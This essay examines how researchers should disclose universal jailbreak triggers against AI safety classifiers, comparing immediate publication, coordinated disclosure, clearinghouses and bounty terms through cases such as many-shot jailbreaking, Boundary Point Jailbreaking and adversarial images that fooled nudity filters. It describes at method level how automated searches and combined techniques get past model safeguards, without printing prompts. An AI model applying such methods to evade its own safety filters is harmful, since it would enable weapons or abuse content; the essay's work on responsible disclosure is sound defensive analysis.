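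In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic says it published the jailbreak partly because it was hard to fix and the company wanted help. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic also wanted AI companies and researchers to share exploits openly, and had already given the details confidentially to many academics and competitors. It thought others would soon discover such a simple attack if they hadn't already. It did not think models at the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", so it wanted people to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

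The confidential briefings had already achieved part of what Anthropic wanted. Publication also reached researchers it had not thought to contact, which is useful when a problem has no good solution. But Anthropic had some defences on its own systems before it published, and it does not report whether its competitors did. A company that discloses a weakness its rivals share should probably warn them and give them time to prepare.

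Anthropic could not explain many-shot jailbreaking without disclosing it, because it is a method, but a researcher can often describe how a universal trigger works without printing the trigger.

Anthropic's reason about catastrophic risk is less convincing now that the company runs classifiers to stop its models from helping people make weapons. Zou and colleagues' judgement that the additional harm was small is also less convincing now, as they expected. Both decisions may have been right for the models of 2023 and 2024, but they are weak precedents for publishing a trigger against a filter that protects a much more capable model.

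### What readers need the exact text for

The best argument for publishing a trigger in full is that other people can check whether it works. In June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and posted screenshots and the model's alleged internal instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Readers cannot settle such a dispute from screenshots, but they could have tried the attack themselves if they had the exact prompt.

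A trigger's exact text is most useful for checking attacks on downloadable classifiers, because anyone can run the same version years later. But published triggers can also stay dangerous longest for these classifiers, since people keep using old copies. Publishing is easier to justify once few people still use the affected version.

A published trigger is less useful for testing a new defence, because a developer can block that one string and pass the test without fixing anything else. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), one of Zou's co-authors, argues that security has no single benchmark because the only attack that matters is one designed to break the particular defence. On this view, researchers mainly need the search method, so they can attack each new classifier afresh. This is a stronger argument for releasing code than for printing a trigger.

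Carlini would give the people who run a system time to fix a flaw if they can. If nobody can fix it, he would publish at once, because waiting only means that more people come to depend on a broken system. He also wants new classes of flaw made public so that others can avoid them. For a hosted classifier, his rule would therefore suggest publishing the general attack early and giving the developer time to block the trigger.

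The argument that customers deserve to know also applies differently to safety classifiers. Someone who learns of a flaw in a web browser can stop using it. When a safety classifier fails, the victims may be people who have never used the chatbot, and a warning does not help them protect themselves. A warning is more useful to companies that build the classifier into their own products, which can add other safeguards or choose another supplier. These companies need to know that the trigger exists, how widely it works and whether the developer has fixed the flaw, all of which they can learn without seeing its text.

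Putting pressure on the developer may not require publishing the text either. Park and Park quote a complaint from 2004 that software companies used to deny bugs and leave them unfixed until researchers began to publish them routinely, and cite evidence that some still do. Publicity may well speed up fixes to classifiers too. But Kolter gave new strings to a reporter, who could tell the public that the attack still worked without printing them. Researchers can also tell the developer in advance when they will publish.

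### Researchers without private access

Supporters of full publication can reply that private sharing leaves out most independent researchers. Anthropic briefed many people about many-shot jailbreaking, but it chose whom to brief, and a graduate student it doesn't know or a critic it dislikes may get nothing. Hall and colleagues also note that unclear company policies still put researchers who disclose AI flaws at risk.

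According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team behind the 2023 attack was working on Meta's downloadable model when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They had not set out to attack commercial chatbots and were surprised that it worked. A company that gave access only to researchers with an approved plan to test its product could easily have missed them. Zou and colleagues later wrote on the website of their company, Gray Swan, that the paper set off a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences, though they have an interest in thinking so.

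This is a good argument against keeping attack research within a small circle, but it does not always require publishing a trigger that still works. Outside researchers can run published code on downloadable classifiers and study the triggers they find. That helps little if they want to know why a particular commercial filter fails, since its weaknesses may be different. They would then need the exact text, but they could still learn a lot from it after the developer has blocked it, for example by testing whether small changes get past the fix.

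## The case for telling the developer first and publishing later

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between withholding a trigger and publishing it immediately. Supporters argue that reporting the trigger privately keeps it from attackers while it is most useful to them, and that the planned publication gives the developer a reason to act. Coordinated disclosure is harder for classifiers than for ordinary software because people can disagree about whether a classifier is fixed, and the same trigger may work on other companies' products.

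### How software security arrived at the practice

Software companies and the researchers who found flaws in their products argued for years about who should decide when to make those flaws public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as the hard-won compromise that resulted. Researchers agreed to wait a few months before publishing, and companies accepted that they could not suppress a finding forever. CERT/CC acted as go-between, which was especially useful when a flaw affected several companies.

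Ninety days became the usual limit, according to Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*. People still disagreed about how strictly to apply it. In 2015, Google and Microsoft fell out after Google enforced its 90-day limit and published a flaw.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) recommended importing methods from computer security "where applicable", and listed responsible disclosure of AI vulnerabilities among the ideas to explore. Whether responsible disclosure suits machine-learning systems depends on who should receive a report, how much notice they need and what would count as a patch. None of these questions has an obvious answer.

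Shayne Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by third parties. Longpre later led *FLARE-AI*, which cites the 2025 paper for the complaint that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable, so a report written for one organisation is of little use to another. *FLARE-AI* argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, and that outsiders bring independence and a wider range of expertise. Its definition of a flaw covers any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, even if nobody has yet been harmed, so it includes a universal trigger as soon as someone finds it.

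### From report to advisory

The process starts with a private report detailed enough for the developer to reproduce the attack. Developers told the *FLARE-AI* team that they need to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed it, since one model may run on a website and inside many other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems that the team compared ask only for the model's name or provide a free-text box for the other details. Someone reporting a trigger would also need to send its text, the requests tried with it and the share of those requests that got past the classifier.

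The developer then confirms the flaw, which can take a lot of work. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how the volunteers and staff who secure PHP, a programming language behind many websites, handled a surge of reports from people using AI. Between July and October 2026, they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. To confirm a trigger, the developer tries the text on new requests.

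While the developer works on a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it confidential. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers to release the corrected version first, then publish an advisory, and only then announce it widely. The advisory is a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy, but it does not have to include a working attack. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

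Without a deadline, a developer could keep the embargo going by never finishing the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets an unusually strict one. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says the team will publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has patched it, so a vendor can't delay publication by stalling. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years.

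Anthropic's policy is more flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

Strict deadlines have drawbacks. According to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that companies might fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, and that companies that could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich also argues against basing deadlines on severity, because severity does not change the chance that attackers will find a flaw. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both that chance and the damage that follows, so it still makes sense to fix severe flaws sooner.

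Coordinated disclosure also depends on the people who find vulnerabilities choosing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who cannot get a fair hearing may publish anyway, for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. If developers can ignore the disclosure process, they may therefore face more of the full disclosure they want to prevent.

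### How long the developer should have

Two events in late 2026 made people in software security reconsider the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the wait to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The company explained that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so it no longer expected flaws to stay private for months. It also noted that models can help write fixes. Project Zero had announced a similar change three days earlier and plans to move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

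Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Its own record also shows that deadlines are hard to meet. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the others were probably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone. But Anthropic had left some serious flaws unpublished past the old 90-day limit and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

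The policy covers what Anthropic reports to others. A separate policy covers reports from outsiders to Anthropic, so the new limits do not bind the company when someone finds a trigger against its classifiers.

The other event was a leak. In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of a memory problem in PHP. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use the problem to run an attacker's code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause. The team then made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

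The embargo failed two days before that date. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video, all of which spread on 20 October. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the fixes a day early. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

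According to Daubois, the rumours were right about the severity of the flaws but wrong about most of the details people needed to respond, and they left out the temporary measure that helped. A leak can therefore alarm defenders without giving them the information a planned advisory would provide.

People also disagree about whether attackers already knew about the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the foundation's complaint about Chainguard, which shipped the fixes to its customers early. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks as his reason, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not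 hold up. If attackers already knew about the flaws, waiting only left users exposed; otherwise, the early fixes may have given them clues.

The PHP case gives some support to both long and short deadlines. Two parties reported the same problem on the same day, as we would expect if Anthropic's argument is right. But Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so the overlap is weak evidence of how often unconnected researchers find the same flaw. A strict 30-day limit would also have expired on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix was ready. Publishing then would have given attackers a way into a large number of websites that had no patch to install.

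A company that hosts its own classifier can act faster, as Anthropic's retraining experiment suggests. Thirty days should be enough to deal with most single triggers on a hosted classifier, but may be too short for one that exposes a fundamental weakness.

### When a classifier counts as fixed

Project Zero no longer makes publication depend on whether a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and that this was especially hard to settle for code that outsiders cannot obtain. Hosted classifiers fall into this category, so the finder cannot see why a trigger has stopped working.

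Developers also disagree with researchers about how much a fix can achieve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The answer probably varies by attack, and it matters for disclosure because researchers who promise to wait for a fix that takes years may effectively never publish.

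The finder and developer could avoid some of this by agreeing on a test when they agree on the embargo. For example, they could try the trigger and 200 variations of it on harmful requests that the developer did not use in making the fix, and call the classifier fixed if fewer than 5% get through. They would also need a limit on new false positives, since a classifier that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

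A fixed publication date is simpler, but it means publishing even if the fix fails. Project Zero accepts this risk for software, partly because it wants vendors to have other ways of protecting users in an emergency. The potential victims of a failed safety classifier often have no such protection. A finder can apply the deadline only to the advisory and keep the trigger text private until the classifier passes the test.

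### Who else to tell

If a trigger also works on other developers' classifiers, fixing one leaves the others open, and attackers can learn from an advisory to try them. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

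The finder may not know which companies to warn. Checking whether a trigger works on other companies' products means attacking those products, which can breach their terms of use. Some reporting programmes also have confidentiality terms that leave it unclear whether the finder may tell anyone else.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among $n$ organisations is

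$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is about 10% for five organisations and 45% for thirty. A finder can reduce the risk by sending the text only to developers whose classifiers it defeats, and a general description to the rest. This does not work for a downloadable classifier, because nobody has a list of everyone who runs a copy. Telling all of them amounts to publishing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle these problems, modelled on CERT/CC. It would have four functions:

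- It would take in reports all year round from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
- It would grade every report against one severity standard, written with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to check the model's answers.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share fixes, for example by hosting shared data for training classifiers.
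- After the embargo, it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

A clearinghouse could check whether a trigger transfers without asking the finder to attack several companies' classifiers. It would also stop developers from grading reports about their own products, and its statistics would let outsiders compare how quickly companies act. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity criteria and let finders warn governments and other affected companies.

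But a clearinghouse would hold a large collection of triggers that still work. *FLARE-AI* warns that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target for attackers, and its own tool stores no reports by default. The tool lets finders write one report and send it to whichever developers and coordinators they choose, including CERT/CC. This avoids repeated paperwork, but finders must still decide who is affected. Neither the clearinghouse nor the tool can make a developer fix anything. The clearinghouse would also depend on developers for its bounty money, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

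### Whether the text should follow the advisory

With ordinary software, publishing the details of a flaw after a patch may do little extra harm, because the patch already reveals them. Silvanovich thinks it is reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the patch, since AI models help them work backwards from it. For this reason, Project Zero no longer gives vendors an extra 30 days after a patch.

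A company fixes a hosted classifier on its own servers, so attackers never receive a patch to study. Publishing the trigger text would therefore give them new information. They could try variations that the fix does not cover, or test the same text on other classifiers.

An advisory is more important because such fixes are invisible. Open-source maintainers had a related argument on a mailing list in May 2026. One of them, Willy Tarreau, had predicted that embargoes would end, and he now publishes fixes quickly but leaves unneeded details out of their notes. Perez (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, objected that this also hides which changes matter for security. A company can fix a hosted classifier even more quietly. Unless someone publishes an advisory, customers may never learn that the filter they relied on had failed.

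Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule that full prompts stay private is a sensible default for triggers that still work. Researchers who need a trigger's text to test a fix could get it privately from the developer or a clearinghouse. The person who found the trigger could reasonably publish it once tests show that it and its close variations fail on every classifier still in wide use. That could take years for a trigger that works against a downloadable classifier.

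### Counting attacker-days

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters that the trigger's text stays private. An attacker-day is one day on which one person who wants to misuse a classifier has a working trigger. Suppose that five attackers find the trigger on their own at the start of the year, and that 500 would use it if someone published it. The developer takes three days to fix a public trigger and 30 days to fix one reported privately. In the last column, the fix doesn't reach a tenth of deployments, such as old copies that people keep running, so each attacker counts as a tenth of an attacker after the fix.

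| What the finder does | Attacker-days in a year if the fix reaches every deployment | Attacker-days in a year if the fix misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody, so there is no fix | 5 × 365 = 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Publishes the trigger at once | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 1,500 + 0.1 × 500 × 362 = 19,600 |
| Reports it, then publishes the trigger after the fix | 5 × 30 = 150 | 150 + 0.1 × 500 × 335 = 16,900 |
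| Reports it and never publishes the trigger | 5 × 30 = 150 | 150 + 0.1 × 5 × 335 ≈ 320 |

If the fix is complete, reporting first is about ten times better than publishing at once, and publishing the text afterwards makes no difference. If the fix misses a tenth of deployments, publishing the text afterwards is more than 50 times worse than keeping it private. Even if the fix misses only 1%, publishing afterwards would raise the total to 1,825, the same as telling nobody.

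The last column may understate the harm of publication. An attacker who needs only one unprotected deployment can search for one, and should then count in full. On that assumption, publishing after the fix results in about 168,000 attacker-days, compared with 1,825 for never publishing.

Different assumptions about the attackers could reverse the ranking. If only 20 people would use a published trigger and the fix is complete, publishing at once results in 60 attacker-days, compared with 150 for a private report. If 50 people would rediscover the trigger instead of five, telling nobody results in 18,250. The dispute is therefore partly about who uses published triggers, who would have found them anyway, and how long a trigger keeps working, including on deployments that a fix misses.

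The developer's speed matters just as much. With the original numbers and a complete fix, a private report is better than immediate publication only if the developer acts within 300 days. Immediate publication would be safer if the developer ignored private reports but responded to public ones in three days.

The calculation leaves out what defenders gain from seeing the trigger. If a tenth of deployments don't get the fix, publishing the trigger afterwards adds about 16,600 attacker-days compared with keeping it private. Publication would reduce the total only if it prevented more than that many elsewhere by helping people build stronger classifiers.

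## What researchers disclose in their papers

Researchers who publish attacks on AI systems follow no common rule on disclosure. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, surveyed fifty papers, most of them about attacks or defences that involve diffusion models, the type of generator behind many image tools. Some teams released their code openly, some observed an embargo, and some included a responsible disclosure statement. Alotaibi and Ahmed took no side, but wrote that the field would benefit from a more uniform norm.

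The survey does not count the papers in each group, so it cannot show which practice is most common, and it covers only a narrow class of attacks. Its checklist for judging a paper's quality has eight questions. One is about whether the researchers released code or another reproducible artefact, but none is about whether they warned anybody. A team that withheld its code for safety would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical team that published everything without warning anybody.

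In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed explained how attacks work without reproducing harmful prompts, outputs or code. They argued that an attacker willing to read several dozen papers would learn little from the survey. That is probably true of determined attackers, but a good survey also saves time for less determined ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed advise researchers to consider contacting affected companies before releasing an attack, especially one that transfers to deployed products.

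### Telling the people whose defences failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences that other researchers had published at machine-learning conferences. Before submitting the paper, they wrote to the researchers behind every defence in "the spirit of responsible disclosure" and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that the recipients could check the results. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for all their attacks so that others could reproduce the results and test the defences again.

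The thirteen defences were research proposals, so there was little to patch and hardly anyone to protect. The advance notice still gave the people who knew each defence best a chance to object if somebody had attacked it incorrectly, which is a good reason to send a trigger to a developer even when nobody expects a quick fix. But the release of all the code is a weak precedent for attacks on a filter in public use, for the same reason that Song and colleagues' release of their triggers is.

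Tramèr later helped attack widely used products. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to images so that AI models interpreted them differently from people. Some of the targets were safety classifiers. Two commercial nudity filters had flagged ten explicit images with an average confidence above 98%. When the team altered the images to resemble toys to a model, both filters classified all 100 altered versions as neutral. Three image generators that had rejected the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy. The disclosure problem is similar to that of universal triggers, although each image needed its own alteration.

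Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI on 3 February 2026 through the company's public security channel and offered to wait two months before publishing. xAI did not respond, and the paper came out in May. The researchers justified publication on the grounds that the vulnerabilities probably exist regardless of their work and that defensive research needs transparency. They had also used only basic techniques that researchers have known for about a decade, and they did not expect models to become robust soon.

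Publishing after two months of silence seems reasonable, since a developer should not be able to extend an embargo by ignoring messages. The choice of recipient is harder to defend, because the attacks also worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and on the two nudity filters. The disclosure statement names only xAI, on the grounds that its Grok chatbot on the social network X was the most prominent product affected. But a small company that sells a nudity filter may have more to gain from a warning than a large one with its own security team.

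### When the weakness is already public

Other researchers do not notify developers because they do not think they have found anything new. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a language model to attack other models automatically and ran it against one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. He withheld the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals. He did not notify the companies, because the prompts relied on widely known ways of disguising a request and he had identified "no novel technical vulnerability".

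Owiredu-Ashley's two decisions are hard to reconcile. He withheld the exact wording because it could help people misuse the models more than it would help research. But if the wording is useful enough to keep from attackers, the companies could have used it too. Anthropic's retraining experiment, for example, started from the text of real attacks. A developer may know that people disguise harmful requests as academic work without knowing which disguises currently get through.

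He had very little to report, which is a reason not to contact the companies, but sending them four prompts takes almost no effort, and they can decide how much attention the prompts deserve. He ran one conversation for each combination of model and goal, so nobody knows how reliably the prompts work. A company that receives many reports could reasonably give this one a low priority.

Withholding the prompts also protects less than it appears to, because Owiredu-Ashley lists the attacking model among the tools he releases, and anyone with enough computing power could use it to write new ones. He ran it on four high-end processors, which keeps out casual users but not a well-funded group. Similarly, Zou and colleagues held back some of their suffixes in 2023 but published the code that finds them.

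Owiredu-Ashley describes his approach as consistent with responsible disclosure norms in the field and cites the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. That report only suggested exploring such norms, but eight years later researchers still cite it as though it had established them.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who proposed the clearinghouse for jailbreaks with Adam Gleave, also found an attack made entirely of published techniques, but he decided to report it. He and Gleave complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, a problem Barton-Cooper experienced himself. In September 2025 he was working on software, which he planned to release, that generates examples of misbehaving AI agents that researchers use to train monitoring systems. Then he noticed that a few hours of changes turned one of its prompts into a template for almost any harmful request.

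He later tested the template on 23 models with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The nine most vulnerable models fully answered between 84% and 100% of the requests. He published the results for each model and named the general techniques involved, with references to earlier work on each. He withheld the prompt and the details of how the techniques fit together, and sent the prompt to the affected companies he could reach.

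His results show why "already public" is a poor test of whether to notify a developer. Every component was public, and companies may well have trained their safeguards against each one, but the combination still worked. A better test is whether the attack gets through the developer's current system. A finder can usually check this, whereas judging novelty requires knowing the whole literature and what the developer has already seen.

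He also nearly published a universal jailbreak by accident, in software meant for safety research. A rule that applies only to papers about attacks would not have covered that software.

The table compares the four cases using the levels of disclosure described earlier.

| Work | Most revealing level published | What the finder held back | Who heard first | Main reason for publishing this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
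| Tramèr and colleagues | Code for every attack | None of the attack code | The researchers behind all 13 defences | Others could reproduce the results and retest the defences |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Attack software, including the attacking model | Successful prompts and two of the five goals | No company | The type of weakness was already public |
| Zhang and colleagues | A known search method, with censored examples | Explicit parts of the images, for decency | xAI, with a two-month embargo | The flaws exist anyway, and defenders need transparency |
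| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak | General mechanism, with results for each model | The prompt and how its parts fit together | The affected companies he could reach | The techniques were public, and people should know which models are vulnerable |

The phrase "responsible disclosure" gives readers little information because researchers use it for different practices, though four cases are too few to show what is typical. Tramèr and colleagues used it for a private check followed by the release of everything, while Owiredu-Ashley used it for withholding prompts without contacting the vendors. Readers need to know separately what the researcher held back and whom the researcher told.

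### Results that companies and institutes publish

Security companies and government bodies also publish attacks, often on their own websites. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) described a jailbreak they had developed at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. They reported that a single prompt could work on all the major frontier models. They also gave technical details of how they created the jailbreak and how it could be extended, which is close to full disclosure. A dramatic demonstration also advertises a security company, which gives the company a reason to publish more than defenders need.

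UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking as part of what it calls its responsible disclosure process. The attack finds universal jailbreaks automatically, and the attacker needs to see only whether the system blocks each input. UK AISI believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers and succeeded completely once. UK AISI also believes it was the first automated attack to beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from attacks written by people.

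Attackers can learn from even a short announcement like this that a search can succeed against two of the strongest filters in use, and that hiding the classifier's scores does not prevent it. But other developers need to know this too, because many of them also rely on attackers being unable to see inside the system.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The ranking contains no prompts, but attackers can use it to choose which product to try first. Barton-Cooper worried that his results for individual models could help attackers in the same way, but he published them partly because they would inform the public and give companies a reason to improve.

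On balance, comparisons of how well different models resist attacks seem worth publishing. An attacker can find the weakest model in an afternoon by trying the same request on several. Customers and regulators are much less likely to run those tests, and a company with poor safeguards has no reason to publish the comparison itself. The case for publishing is weaker if the ranking appears before the lowest-ranked company has heard about the specific attacks.

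### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, built his reputation on public releases. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of models that anyone can download, and offered $500,000 in a challenge to find and report new risks. Pliny announced on X that he had jailbroken the models. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) noted that he had published his findings instead of submitting them privately to OpenAI.

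A private report could not have fixed the copies that people had already downloaded, though it might have helped OpenAI prepare its next release. The case for reporting privately was much stronger for Fable 5, which Anthropic hosts. But SecurityWeek reported that he went public in that case too, shortly after the model's release in June 2026.

A jailbreak could have consequences far beyond the person who used it. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had received a US government directive and understood that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. According to a notice reproduced by Willison, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos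 5 on 12 June to comply with export controls, and restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic described a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Pliny claimed something different, that he had bypassed the safety layer in general, so there is little reason to blame his post for the suspension.

In a message that circulated as a repost in July 2026, Pliny purportedly said he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. A repost is weak evidence, and outsiders could confirm the story only if he later published the jailbreak or a developer acknowledged his report. If the story is true, one of the best-known jailbreakers who publish openly had found a reason to wait, and the events of June may explain it. Once governments are willing to restrict a model because of a jailbreak, publishing one can leave every user without the model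 for weeks, including people who jailbreak models for fun. This gives jailbreakers a selfish reason to report privately, though it could also persuade some of them to report nothing.

### What conferences require

Academic conferences could make disclosure more uniform, since researchers want their papers accepted, but in 2025 the four most relevant conferences had quite different rules.

IEEE Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had the clearest rule on notifying vendors. Its call for papers said that informing the vendor protects users in nearly every case, and that 45 to 90 days before publication is an ethical disclosure period. Authors could submit a paper before telling the vendor, but they had to explain in the submission what they had done or planned to do about disclosure. The two months that Zhang and colleagues offered xAI met this standard, but the few days that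 Zou and colleagues gave four companies in 2023 did not. Owiredu-Ashley would have had to persuade reviewers that vendors need no notice of a known type of weakness.

USENIX Security, another leading security conference, required every paper to discuss ethics. It also introduced an open science policy under which authors share their data and code by default and must justify anything they withhold.

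NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing, relied on checklists. NeurIPS asked authors about harmful uses of their work and about safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models. It encouraged authors to release code but allowed them to decline, and reviewers could reject a paper for lacking code only if the code was central to its contribution. ACL asked whether authors had discussed the risks of their work. Neither checklist had a question about warning the company whose product the authors had attacked.

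Demands for open artefacts conflict most directly with withholding a trigger when the trigger is the paper's main result. Reviewers cannot tell whether the attack works without the trigger's text, and a default of openness makes withholding it look like something to excuse. USENIX's policy allows justified exceptions, and its artefact evaluation committee could offer a practical way to use them. A few members could test the trigger in confidence and confirm the reported success rate, so that the paper could be published without it. They would need to run the test before the developer blocked the trigger.

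Conference rules also miss much of the relevant work. HiddenLayer published on its own website and Pliny posts on social media. Many academics put a paper online before any conference has reviewed it, so a reviewer can object to a printed trigger only after it is public. The rules probably do the most good by making researchers plan for disclosure before they start attacking a product.

### Release on request

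Some researchers withhold material from their papers but share it with people they trust. Owiredu-Ashley invites researchers who want to replicate his work to request the full artefacts, and offers summaries of the two hidden goals to "verified AI safety researchers". Barton-Cooper may give an unredacted account of his jailbreak to affected companies and AI safety institutes. Applicants must state their name, organisation and intended use.

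Sharing on request has worked well for defences. Tramèr and colleagues got the source code of all thirteen defences they studied, either from public releases or by asking. But the researchers who built those defences had little reason to worry about who was asking, since a defence's code does not help anyone bypass a deployed filter. Someone who shares a working trigger has to decide whether each applicant is honest, usually with no way to check or to enforce a promise of secrecy.

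Checking which organisation people belong to makes vetting easier, but it favours those who already have good connections. An employee of a national safety institute can prove who she is with an official email address, but an independent researcher often cannot. Owiredu-Ashley and Pliny both work outside the large institutions, and Owiredu-Ashley does not explain how he would verify anyone. Individual authors also change jobs, lose files and stop answering email, so a result that others can check this year may be impossible to check in five years.

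An institution could hold the trigger instead. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be a natural choice, though a national safety institute could also do it. The staff could apply the same test to every applicant and record who received the trigger.

Researchers can also use a standard tool from cryptography to prove later that they did not change a withheld trigger. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code or find a second text that produces it. The researcher joins the trigger $t$ to a long random string $r$ and prints

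$$c = H(r \,\|\, t)$$

in the paper. The random string stops attackers from testing guesses at a short trigger. When the researcher eventually releases $r$ and $t$, anyone can recompute $c$ and confirm that this is the text the researcher had at the time of publication. The code does not show that the trigger ever worked, so somebody independent still has to test it before the developer blocks it. With both the code and a record of that test, readers could check a claim like Pliny's years later, and nobody would have had to publish a working bypass in the meantime.

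## What reporting programmes let researchers publish

A researcher who reports a bypass to an AI company may have to give up the right to publish anything about it. In 2026, someone who got past OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons could earn $50,000 by agreeing to keep it confidential. Anthropic paid nothing for bypasses of its cyberattack classifiers, but researchers could publish them after agreeing on a date with the company. Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

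### Bounties that require silence

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

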